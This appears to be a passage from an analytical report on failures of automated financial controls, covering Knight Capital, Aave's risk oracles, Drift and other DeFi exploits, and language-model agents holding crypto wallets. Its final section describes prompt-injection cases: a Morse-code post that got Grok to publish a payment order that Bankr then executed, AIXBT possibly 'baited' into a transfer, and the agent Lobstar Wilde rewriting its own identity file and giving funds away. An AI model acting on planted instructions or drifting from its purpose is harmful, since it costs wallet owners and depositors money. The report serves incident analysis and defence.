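Knight Capital's loss came from a change that nobody at the firm intended. In 2012 the firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for exchanges and other trading venues, so an order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to decisions about this program over nine years.

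SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep trading after filling the customer's order.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, starting on 1 August. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would switch on the new function instead. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server received the update.

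Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. Given an order for 1,000 shares, Power Peg could send ten orders for 100 shares each and then keep sending more, because it no longer counted how many shares had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to SMARS.

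In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. It bought $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy, sold short $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million as a result. Its trades also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

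Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

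Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they returned the seven servers that were working properly to the earlier code, a common way to repair a bad update. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trades even if no one had found the cause, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. On the simplifying assumption that it built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

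An earlier mistake had given Knight a reason to review its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges.

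### Which safeguards would have helped

An automatic limit on Knight's total position could have stopped SMARS early, since the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account where they first appeared. Such a limit might not have helped Two Sigma, where the altered models could do harm through trades of ordinary size. A check for models that had become too similar exposed the changes at Two Sigma, but it would not have detected the problem at Knight.

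A second reviewer would have had a much easier job at Knight than at Two Sigma. At Knight, the reviewer would only have needed to notice that one of eight servers held different code, and the SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have averted the failure. At Two Sigma, engineers already handled the tickets, but to object to one they would have had to understand what the parameter did and why the modeller wanted to change it.

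Software that compares live settings and code with the last approved version might have helped both firms. It could have flagged Knight's eighth server and the edits the Two Sigma modeller made without a ticket. It would have missed the edits he made through tickets, because they looked approved, and it would not have revealed that Power Peg's counting function no longer worked.

A delay alone would have achieved little. Knight began installing the code five days before the new programme opened, and the first warning e-mail arrived almost 90 minutes before the market opened. Two Sigma's managers had more than four years between the first warnings and the discovery of the altered parameters. The calculation in the theory section assumed that a longer delay lets more depositors escape, but these firms had time and did not use it. Two Sigma's clients could not have used a delay either unless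 someone had told them about the changes.

Changing people's incentives would probably have helped more at Two Sigma than at Knight. Clients bore most of Two Sigma's losses, while the modeller's pay may have depended on the settings he could edit. Knight was trading with its own money, so it already had a strong reason to avoid a loss of $460 million.

### Changes that regulators never see

Regulators usually investigate after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Two Sigma says it reported the changes itself. If staff at another firm change live parameters every day without causing harm, or cause harm that nobody detects, no enforcement order will describe those changes.

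We therefore cannot tell from the two orders how risky such changes are. The harmful edits may have been a tiny fraction of the total if Two Sigma's staff made 100,000 edits to live parameters in those 21 months, but they were a large fraction if staff made only 200. If Wu is right that unapproved changes were common, that counts against the firm's controls, but it also suggests that most such changes did no serious damage.

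These cases are also weak evidence of how well a safeguard works. The SEC's view that a check by a second technician could have saved Knight is plausible, because the missing code was easy to see. But other brokers may have worked for years without such a check and had no accident, while some that used one may have had accidents anyway. Measuring the benefit would require comparing both groups. Enforcement orders are a poor source for that comparison because the market access rule requires only "reasonably designed" controls. A broker whose reasonable controls fail may not have broken the rule, so the published cases will tend to involve firms whose controls were missing or weak.

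## Post-mortems of lending and exchange protocols

Changes to a blockchain protocol are easier to trace than changes inside an investment firm, because the public ledger records each new setting, when it took effect and which account sent it. The ledger does not record reasons, and the people who explain them afterwards usually have something at stake. In the best-documented case, the lending protocol Aave used a wrong price on 10 March 2026, and borrowers lost collateral through no fault of their own. Chaos Labs, whose software caused the error, published *Post-Mortem* (2026). LlamaRisk, a second adviser to Aave, published *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026). LlamaRisk wanted the power to check that software and took over Chaos Labs' work a month later.

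### Collateral, liquidation and the price cap

Aave is the largest lending protocol on blockchains, and a DAO governs it. Many of its borrowers use the token wstETH as collateral. People earn rewards for locking up ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, to help run the network, and wstETH represents locked ether plus its accumulated rewards. Its value in ether therefore rises by roughly 3% a year and had reached about 1.228 ETH by March 2026. Some people borrow ether against wstETH, buy more wstETH with it and repeat, so that they earn rewards on far more than their own money. Aave lets them borrow close to the full value of their collateral because the prices of wstETH and ether normally move together.

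Aave measures the safety of each loan by a health factor:

health factor = (collateral × its price × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt.

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that Aave counts toward a loan's health factor. If the health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus, which was 1% for these loans. Automated programs compete to do this within seconds. Liquidation protects depositors, who would lose money if a debt outgrew its collateral.

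Take an invented borrower with 100 wstETH and a debt of 115 ETH, and assume a threshold of 95%.

| Price of 1 wstETH | Collateral that counts | Health factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.228 ETH (market rate) | 116.7 ETH | 1.014 |
| 1.1939 ETH (the rate Aave used) | 113.4 ETH | 0.986 |

The loan is safe at the first price but can be liquidated at the second. A liquidator who repays half the debt, 57.5 ETH, receives 48.6 wstETH at the false price with the bonus included, and can sell it for 59.7 ETH. The borrower loses the 2.2 ETH difference, more than a quarter of the 7.8 ETH by which the collateral exceeded the debt.

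Lenders also have to worry about prices that are too high. Someone who could inflate the reported value of wstETH could borrow more than the collateral was worth and never repay. Aave guards against this with the Correlated Asset Price Oracle (CAPO), which puts a ceiling on the exchange rate:

ceiling = anchor rate × (1 + permitted yearly growth × years since the anchor date).

If the market rate is above the ceiling, Aave uses the ceiling. The ceiling grows from an anchor, a past exchange rate and its date, which must be updated periodically. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025), a proposal to Aave's voters, gave the permitted growth for wstETH as 9.68% a year, about three times the real growth, so the ceiling moves further above the market rate each month the anchor isn't updated. The wstETH anchor dated from early 2024. By March 2026 the formula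 gave a ceiling of about 1.39, some 13% above the market rate, so a manipulator could have inflated the rate substantially before the ceiling applied.

### The first update by a new Risk Agent

Chaos Labs proposed to let software update the anchors, and Aave's voters approved the plan in July 2025. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes how software run by Chaos Labs calculates a new value and publishes it on the blockchain. A contract called a Risk Agent checks the value against fixed limits and, if it passes, changes the setting automatically. Aave's voters keep the highest authority and can withdraw an agent's permissions, but nobody approves individual updates, so a second autonomous program sets some of the lending software's rules.

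The vote that switched on the Risk Agent for price caps took effect on the morning of 10 March, and the agent made its first change about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC.

Chaos Labs' software was supposed to replace the old anchor of 1.1572 with the exchange rate from seven days earlier, 1.2282, a rise of 6.1%. But the contract allowed a rise of only 3% every three days, to stop anyone who seized control of the updates from raising the ceiling quickly. The software therefore submitted the highest rate allowed, 1.1919. The limit did not apply to the anchor's date, which the software set to seven days earlier, as planned.

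The contract now held a rate of 1.1919 for a day when the true rate had been 1.2282. A week's permitted growth adds only about 0.002, so the ceiling was 1.1939. That was below the market rate, and Aave's price for wstETH fell about 2.85%, from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, although no market price had moved. Any loan against wstETH with a health factor below 1.0288 could then be liquidated. According to the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, Aave's two main Ethereum markets, Core and Prime, share one wstETH price feed, so the error affected both.

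With an anchor of 1.1919, a date at least about four months back would have avoided this, because the formula would then have set the ceiling above the market rate. The software could not use the date on which wstETH had actually traded at 1.1919, because that was in early 2025 and the contract rejects anchors more than 180 days old. It would have had to choose a historically wrong date that gave a sensible ceiling, or else move the rate and the date forward together over several updates.

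Liquidators carried out 47 liquidations in about two minutes, taking 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Chaos Labs paused its price-cap updates at 13:13 and confirmed at 14:11 that it had found the cause. Chaos Labs and the engineering firm BGD Labs then jointly signed a manual correction to the faulty update, which had needed no signature, and the price was right again at 15:54.

In the theory section's example, guardians could stop an agent within half an hour. At Aave, guardians that fast would still have acted long after the damage was done. Chaos Labs took one emergency step, cutting the limit on new wstETH borrowing to one token in each market. This protected against further trouble while the price was wrong, but the limit was still in force on 14 March, when ACI's *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* proposed lifting it. People who had nothing to do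 with the incident could not borrow wstETH in those markets for at least four days.

### What the borrowers lost

News reports, such as The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), put the size of the incident at $26 million or more. That figure is the value of what changed hands. The loss was much smaller, about $1 million, because liquidators paid off a borrower's debt in exchange for the collateral.

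Reports differ even on the large figures. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reported $21.2 million on Core and $5.7 million on Prime, which together equal the value of 10,938 wstETH at the false price. Rekt's *Aave* values the same tokens at $27.78 million, close to their value at the correct price.

TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), the proposal to refund the borrowers, is the clearest source on the loss. TokenLogic, which works on Aave's finances, separates the 382.8 ETH that borrowers lost because their collateral sold too cheaply from the 129.7 ETH they lost in liquidation bonuses.

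| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 512.5 ETH | Everything the borrowers lost, according to TokenLogic |
| 499 ETH | What liquidators gained, according to Chaos Labs: the same total without a fee of 13.3 ETH that went to Aave |
| $1.03 million | Everything the borrowers lost, according to LlamaRisk |
| 345 ETH | The most that Aave would have to add from its own treasury, according to Chaos Labs' first estimate |
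| 316.9 ETH | Aave's net cost after a later recovery, according to TokenLogic |

LlamaRisk's total of $1.03 million is about 498 ETH at the ether price it used. That total includes Aave's fee, so it is not directly comparable with Chaos Labs' 499 ETH, which leaves the fee out. LlamaRisk and TokenLogic agree on the bonuses to within 1 ETH and differ only in their estimates of how cheaply the collateral sold, by about 14 ETH, or $29,000.

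Part of the money came back. Liquidators had bid to have their transactions placed directly after the faulty update, and under the auction's rules, 141.6 ETH went back to the account that had sent it. Chainlink Labs, which owns the account, agreed to pass the sum on to Aave. BGD Labs later negotiated the return of another 41.6 ETH from one of the traders involved.

TokenLogic proposed that Aave's treasury cover the rest. Aave's token holders would then pay for an error in Chaos Labs' software, whereas Knight Capital had lost its own money. One participant in the discussion supported paying the borrowers at once but wanted the company responsible to repay the treasury, since a supplier that never pays for its mistakes has little reason to prevent them.

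### A rare accident or a predictable one

In its first report, Chaos Labs called the incident a misaligned configuration and said it revealed no flaw in the design of the price cap or of the software that updated it. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply in the same forum thread, attributed the incident to Chaos Labs' software. It argued that because the contract's 3% limit was fixed and public, the software should have produced only updates that made sense within it. LlamaRisk added that testing the update on a copy of the blockchain beforehand would have shown the ceiling falling below the market price.

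Chaos Labs then accepted responsibility as the operator of the software when answering questions beneath its *Post-Mortem*, but still described the failure as a narrow edge case. The exchange rate of wstETH rises by less than 0.1% a week, so a required jump of 6.1% was possible only because nobody had refreshed the anchor for more than a year. Chaos Labs' software had made thousands of updates to Aave's settings without incident.

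That record covers other settings and is weak evidence about the price cap, where this was the first update. Chaos Labs had argued for automation in 2025 because people refreshed anchors too rarely, so the first run was bound to encounter old ones. Rekt also relays a report by YAM, another commentator, that the software had calculated a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before the Risk Agent was connected and could act on it. If that is right, comparing the software's practice runs with market prices would have exposed the fault.

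The public specification would not have helped a reviewer much. Aave's voters had approved a limit of 5% every 14 days, but the contract in use allowed 3% every three days. The approved limit would also have produced a false price, though with a smaller error. A 5% rise gives an anchor of 1.2151 and a ceiling of about 1.217, roughly 0.9% below the market. LlamaRisk, which had supported the 2025 proposal, warned at the time that too tight a ceiling would undervalue people's collateral, but it expected this to limit their borrowing and did not mention liquidation.

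Chaos Labs promised a check that would reject any update whose ceiling fell below the current rate plus some room for growth. It was more doubtful about a forum suggestion to halt liquidations whenever the reported price suddenly dropped below the market price. During a real manipulation, the market rate is false and the ceiling must be below it to work, so a contract that compares only those two numbers cannot distinguish an attack from a mistake in the ceiling.

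### The interest-rate software that cut rates under stress

A month earlier, another of Chaos Labs' automated systems, which controlled one part of Aave's interest rates, had behaved in a way that its published description did not predict. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) uses blockchain data to reconstruct what the system did.

A lending pool's utilisation is the share of its deposits that borrowers have taken out. At 100%, depositors who want to withdraw have to wait until someone repays. Aave therefore charges a low rate up to a chosen level of utilisation, called the kink, and a steeply rising one beyond it. For wrapped ether (WETH, a form of ether that contracts can handle more easily), the kink was at 92% and the rate there was 2.35%. Above the kink,

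rate = 2.35% + slope2 × (utilisation − 92%) ÷ 8%.

The parameter slope2 sets how much the borrowing rate rises as utilisation goes from a threshold called the kink to 100%. Aave's voters had long kept it at 20%. Under the new system, the Slope2 Risk Oracle, it started at 8% and was meant to rise the longer utilisation stayed above the kink.

Utilisation crossed 92% on 6 February 2026. Six hours later, with utilisation at 95.4%, the software lowered slope2 from 8% to 6.5%. Borrowers then paid 5.1%. They would have paid 5.8% if slope2 had stayed at 8%, and 10.9% if it had been 20%, as in earlier years. The software did not raise slope2 until 20 hours after utilisation crossed 92%, and slope2 never went above 9.75% during the two weeks that LlamaRisk studied. It later stayed below 8% for 125 consecutive hours. That period overlapped with a second squeeze, in which one user withdrew WETH worth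 about $139 million and utilisation reached 99.85%.

LlamaRisk regarded 8% as a published minimum that the software had gone below. Chaos Labs replied in the same thread that 8% was a starting value it was free to adjust, and that it had made the cut deliberately. Rewards for staking ether were falling, and anyone who wanted to stake more faced a queue of over 60 days. Chaos Labs argued that, in those conditions, a jump in borrowing costs could have pushed many heavily indebted borrowers to unwind their positions at once and damaged the collateral behind other loans. The pool was left with no unpaid debts. Chaos Labs attributed the long gaps between changes to the limits on updates and to a threshold below which the software ignored adjustments.

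The limits on updates cannot explain why the increases were so small. Aave allowed slope2 to move by four percentage points every eight hours, so the software could have raised it from 8% to 12% at once and to 16% eight hours later. Its two increases on 7 February were 1.9 and 1.4 points. Chaos Labs may have been right that a lower rate was safer that week, but the defence of the cut is weaker as a reading of the specification. Under the specification, the cost of borrowing above the kink would only rise with the size and length of the excess, and limits would apply "mechanically, not heuristically". Aave's voters had approved a rule, and depositors got the operator's judgement instead, which is the situation Kydland and Prescott warned about.

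Chaos Labs' reply attributes the low rates to a deliberate decision in one place and to its algorithm in another. Its code and internal settings were private, so nobody outside the company could settle the matter.

### Who signs at Aave now

After the March incident, LlamaRisk proposed that it co-sign changes to Aave's risk settings. It also asked for a review of every live Risk Agent that would consider the worst update each agent's limits permitted. LlamaRisk had an interest in the outcome, since both steps would enlarge its role.

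Events overtook the proposal. BGD Labs had already decided to leave Aave over a dispute about control of the project, and left on 1 April. Chaos Labs announced its departure a few days later, as yyctrader reported in *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*. The two firms had been the only signers of a two-of-two multisig for manual changes. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) reports that LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, replaced them on 17 networks. LlamaRisk recommends changes and Aave Labs reviews them. Both must still sign, so either can block a change. When a forum member asked what would happen if they disagreed, LlamaRisk described the division of work but no way to break a tie, although Aave's voters can still make a change themselves.

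LlamaRisk thus got its co-signature, but only on changes that people make by hand. The automated updates from Chaos Labs' software stopped after 8 April, and LlamaRisk took over the software's tasks manually, including the price caps.

Old anchors were a problem again at the end of April, when LlamaRisk (2026) listed 21 price caps across Aave that it considered too loose or about to become so. The cap for wstETH on the Polygon network was almost 14% above the market price, with an anchor 803 days old. The cap for sUSDe, a dollar-based token that earns interest, was 52% above the market price. LlamaRisk proposed a DAO vote to set new anchors for all 21 caps. In the March incident, a cap that was too low had cost borrowers about $1 million, whereas caps that are too high cause losses only if someone manipulates a price, and those losses fall on depositors.

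*[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, drafted when Chaos Labs and BGD Labs still worked for Aave, proposed a one-day timelock during which LlamaRisk could cancel a change. It covered manual changes first and left automated ones for later, partly because they might need different delays. It also let a separate group of guardians cut borrowing limits without waiting. If the same timelock had applied to the Risk Agent for price caps, LlamaRisk would have had a day to compare 1.1939 with the market.

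In May 2026, Aave's voters renewed LlamaRisk's contract almost unanimously and expanded its role, for 3 million GHO, Aave's dollar-pegged token, and 5,000 AAVE tokens a year. The firm promised new automated systems that the DAO would own and could inspect. The first, for tokens from the yield-trading protocol Pendle, is designed so that governance owns every contract and the risk manager can only propose values, according to LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* describes the contracts as installed on Ethereum, awaiting an activation vote, and giving no role to any LlamaRisk key. This would answer the complaint about secrecy. A public program could still contain a mismatch like the one in March, but other people would have a chance to find it before it caused harm.

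### Drift Protocol and the council that lost control

Unlike the people who changed settings at Aave, whoever took control of Drift Protocol on 1 April 2026 had no right to do so. Drift Protocol is an exchange for derivatives and loans on the Solana blockchain. (Its name is unrelated to drift as defined earlier.) The exchange held about $309 million and lost roughly $285 million of it, according to the research firm Four Pillars (2026). Drift Protocol itself put the loss at about $280 million, in a statement relayed by WuBlockchain (2026) in *Drift Loses $285 Million*.

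A single administrator role had authority over the exchange. Its holder could approve a new collateral token, choose its price source, decide how much of its value counted as collateral, and set withdrawal limits. A five-member Security Council controlled the role through a multisig, and any two members could transfer it to someone else immediately.

The attacker obtained approvals from two members and used them to take over the administrator role. The attacker then accepted an almost worthless token as collateral, set its price, let it count at the maximum rate, and raised the withdrawal limits until they had no effect. Under the exchange's rules, the attacker could now withdraw other people's deposits against that collateral as an ordinary loan. Omer Goldberg, the founder of Chaos Labs, estimated that the theft itself took about ten seconds. About two hours after the attack began, the team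 publicly warned users to stop depositing.

Three security firms had audited parts of the code between 2022 and 2024, and Four Pillars found that the code worked as the firms had verified. Admitting tokens and changing limits were legitimate functions. The audits did not cover who could call these functions, or whether one person should be able to use all of them in a single transaction.

Accounts differ on how the attacker obtained the two members' approvals. Drift Protocol reported no sign of stolen keys and believes that the attacker deceived the members about what they were signing. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, thought it likely that the attacker had also gained control of members' devices or keys. The remedy depends on which account is right, because protecting keys better does not stop a member from being deceived into signing. Four Pillars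 contrasts the case with Resolv, another protocol, which had been compromised ten days earlier because a single key held a critical power. Drift Protocol's second signature added less protection than it seemed to, since the same deception could work on both signers.

Four Pillars gives the council's timelock on the day of the theft as zero seconds, and Goldberg also said there was none. Five days earlier, on 27 March, a new multisig had replaced the old one after a change of members. Both Four Pillars and Drift Protocol's timeline describe this change as planned, but neither gives the delay that applied before it. The rightful holders may therefore have removed a safeguard just before they needed it, or the council may never have had one. The change of members did not shut out the attacker, who by 30 March again had usable approvals from two of the five members.

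A delay of even one day would have given the other three members and the depositors a chance to notice that the administrator role was about to pass to a stranger. The warning would have been unusually clear, because a council member can spot an unknown account without the expertise needed to judge a change to slope2.

Circle could also have frozen the more than $50 million in USDC among the stolen money. The thief moved much of the money through Circle's own transfer service over several hours without being stopped, and critics blamed Circle for acting too slowly. Four Pillars points out that many people in the industry had long objected to Circle having the power to freeze USDC at all.

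### Beanstalk and Compound: two older cases about waiting

Beanstalk, an Ethereum protocol that issued a dollar-pegged token, let its depositors vote on changes in proportion to their deposits, so there was no small council to deceive. Proposals normally stayed open for about a week, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority put one into effect after one day.

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the Beanstalk protocol's funds to themselves. A day later, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed and executed the proposal, and repaid the loan. Such loans, called flash loans, need no collateral because the whole transaction fails if the borrower does not repay by the end of it. Beanstalk lost about $182 million in value, of which the attacker kept less than half.

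Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the decisive vote. The harmful proposal was public during that time, but it had almost no support until the last moment, so an observer had little reason to think it could pass. A timelock between the vote and its effect would have given depositors time to withdraw after a proposal to take their money had passed. Beanstalk could also have counted only votes from deposits made before the proposal, which would have made a loan of a few seconds useless for voting. When Beanstalk reopened that August, a multisig of community members had the final say over changes. This was closer to the kind of arrangement that failed at Drift Protocol four years later, though it required more signatures.

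Compound, another lending protocol on Ethereum, had the kind of delay that Beanstalk lacked, and in 2021 that delay made an accident worse. Compound rewards its users with a token called COMP. Proposal 62, which took effect at the end of September, was meant to change how the protocol divided those rewards between lenders and borrowers. A small error in how the new code compared two numbers let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Users' deposits were safe, but about 280,000 COMP, worth over $80 million, could be claimed in error.

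People noticed the mistaken rewards within hours, and a fix was easy to write. But every change to Compound had to go through a waiting period, a vote and a two-day timelock, which together took about a week. Robert Leshner, the founder, said that no one, including his company, could switch off the rewards sooner. He could only ask people to return what they had received by mistake and offer to let them keep a tenth.

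On 3 October, while the repair was still going through the governance process, someone called a public function that topped up the faulty rewards contract from a reserve. Nobody had called it for about two months, so it released about 202,000 COMP at once, worth more than $60 million. The repair took effect about a week later.

In the theory section's calculation, this is the harm from a long delay. Compound could have reduced it without the danger of quick changes by giving its guardian power over the rewards. The guardian could already pause new borrowing and several other functions immediately, but not the rewards.

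## Incident reports on language-model agents with wallets

When a language-model agent makes a bad payment, the instructions, notes and messages that led to it are usually stored on servers the operator controls, so the public depends on the operator's account of them. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, agents sent tokens worth roughly $100,000 to $450,000 at market prices. These sums are much smaller than the losses in the previous section, and came from the agents' own wallets rather than from depositors.

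### AIXBT and the two queued replies

AIXBT, an automated account that comments on cryptocurrency markets, appeared on X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024. People who hold the AIXBT token can use its data service. The agent also had a wallet that its makers used to build model portfolios. They called it a simulation wallet, but it held real ether. At about 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025, the wallet sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,000, to a stranger.

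According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into the private dashboard from which the project's staff control the agent. The intruder queued two malicious replies, and the agent then sent the money. 0rxbt insisted that nobody had manipulated the agent itself. The agent's own account had posted a different explanation. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post saying that AIXBT "got baited" into making the payment and had learned a hard lesson about automating large transactions.

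If 0rxbt is right, the attacker gained the operator's power to change the agent's instructions and used it. Even a model that was very good at resisting tricks might have obeyed, because the order came through the channel its makers used. If the agent's post is right, the attacker needed no special access, and anyone on X might have done the same with a persuasive message. The team responded by pausing the dashboard, changing servers and moving its keys. Those steps make sense after a break-in but would do little to stop another persuasive message.

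The agent's posts are poor evidence because a language model writes from the text it receives, and nothing in the reports suggests that AIXBT could read its server's access records. Another of its posts put the loss at only 30 ETH. After 0rxbt published his account of a break-in, the agent's posts agreed with it and promised better security after the server move.

0rxbt was in a much better position to know, but also had a reason to prefer this explanation. The team could fix a stolen login, but a model that strangers could persuade to give away its money would mean a flaw in what the project was promoting. The AIXBT token had already fallen more than 21% that day. The Block noted that there was no detailed technical account of the attack, and was unsure whether it was an exploit or a scam. Both explanations could also be partly true, since an intruder might have used the dashboard to send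 the model a message that it treated as a genuine instruction.

In 0rxbt's version of events, only the operator could have noticed in time, because the agent's followers could see its posts but not the queue behind them. Anyone on the team who checked the queue might have spotted two unfamiliar replies, but the reports mention no alert about the login and no requirement that a second person approve what went into the queue. A spending limit in the wallet would have reduced the loss whichever version is true.

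### Grok, Bankr and an order that nobody meant to give

It is disputed whether an attacker needed to get into the operator's system at AIXBT, but the attacker in the Grok and Bankr case clearly did not need to.

Grok, a chatbot made by the AI company xAI, answers questions on X from its own public account. Bankr, a separate service, has a bot that reads posts on X and turns ordinary sentences into cryptocurrency transactions. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so it had created one for Grok on the Base blockchain. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

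This rule may be reasonable for a person, who decides what to post. But Grok's account posts replies to strangers, who can influence what those replies contain, so anyone who could get Grok to write a suitable sentence could control the wallet.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the May 2026 attack. The wallet first acquired a membership token for Bankr's club, which reportedly expanded what the wallet could do through Bankr. The attacker then sent Grok a post with a payment instruction hidden in Morse code. Grok translated it and published the result in plain English, tagging Bankr's bot. The bot treated the translation as an order from Grok's account and sent the attacker 3 billion DebtReliefBot (DRB) tokens, a transfer it reported on 4 May. The tokens were worth about $174,000, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000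 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker's original post has disappeared, so this account relies partly on other people's descriptions of it.

The serious mistake was in how Bankr decided whose words counted as an order. Nobody stole a private key, and Grok did what people often ask a chatbot to do. A bank would make a similar mistake if it debited an interpreter's account because the interpreter translated someone else's request for money.

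Two rules had changed before the theft, one of them a permission. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the wallet its membership token as a gift. The owner of a blockchain address usually cannot refuse a token, so a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions without anyone's approval. The security firm SlowMist criticised Bankr for granting risky permissions through membership alone, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified a membership token in the wallet beforehand. If someone else had put it there, the attacker exploited a permission that was already too broad.

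The other change was in Bankr's code. An earlier version of its agent ignored all replies from Grok, because the developers had foreseen that one language model might pass planted instructions to another. They later rewrote the agent and did not carry the block over. The charity's wallet lost its check on permitted protocols in the same way. The account of Bankr's rewrite comes from 0xDeployer, but the admission is believable because it reflects badly on Bankr.

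Bankr's developers were the people most likely to notice the gap. They already knew about the danger, and they could have found the gap by sending the new version one test order from Grok's account. Anyone could see the gift of the membership token on the public ledger, but it would have alarmed only someone who knew which powers Bankr attached to the token. If no one at xAI administered the wallet, its supposed controller probably wasn't watching it.

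Accounts conflict over who held the wallet's key. Bankr said it neither kept the wallet for Grok nor held its keys. SlowMist described the wallet as custodial, which normally means the service holds the key on the user's behalf. Both could be partly right if another company stored the key and signed whenever Bankr asked, as some cloud key services do. Either way, Bankr's software could trigger payments from the wallet, which mattered more in this theft than where the key was stored.

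0xDeployer said that 80% of the money was returned. BitcoinWorld gives a range of 80% to 88% and describes the rest as an unofficial bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If the group is right, the recovery depended on the attacker's failure to hide his identity, which future victims cannot count on.

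Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok and pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops their wallets from acting on replies on X. These controls protect only accounts whose owners turn them on, so Bankr's own block is more useful for a wallet that nobody administers.

### Lobstar Wilde and the memory that disappeared

The third case involved no attacker. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 as a personal experiment. He used OpenClaw, a framework for running language-model agents, and gave the agent an X account, trading tools, books and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, called LOBSTAR. They directed the token's trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent about 5% of all the tokens.

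Pash has described the agent's purpose in two ways. In his public launch, quoted in SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told the agent to make no mistakes and promised that it would document its path to becoming a millionaire. News reports accordingly described an experiment in turning $50,000 into $1 million. After the loss, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he said he had told the agent "to be himself and have fun". He may have given it both instructions, or the first may have been mainly for the audience.

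At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads SOUL.md, a file that describes who the agent is supposed to be. The agent Lobstar Wilde could edit this file and kept adding ideas from whatever it was reading. One of the books was Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which Pash summarises as an argument that people must squander excess wealth. The agent then began giving money away. When someone begged in the replies to its posts, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and publish a mocking comment.

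Whether this was drift depends on which of the agent's purposes one judges it by. An agent meant to multiply its money by twenty probably should not give it to strangers, although Pash points out that the spectacle increased trading, which brought fees back to the wallet. If its only purpose was to enjoy itself, it was following its instructions. Pash, the designer, saw the habit develop, found it amusing and let it continue. An outside depositor who had put in money because of the launch post might have judged the gifts very differently.

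The retrospective does not establish that the agent began giving money away because it had rewritten its identity. Pash never says that the agent wrote the habit into SOUL.md. Although SOUL.md was intact after a later crash, he describes the agent as rediscovering the habit from old conversations. The book, the edits and the gifts came within a few days of one another, and several things could have produced the habit, including the attention the first gifts attracted.

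An agent that saves its thoughts to an identity file risks drifting from its original identity. If it reads a book and saves a thought about it, the model receives that thought as part of its identity in the next session. The thought then affects what the agent reads, does and saves. Each edit may look harmless to an operator who checks only the latest one. Someone would have to compare the file with the original to see how much it had changed. Slides from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) list "soul" deviation and identity drift among the threats to agents that handle money, alongside stolen keys and planted text.

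### How the agent lost track of its tokens

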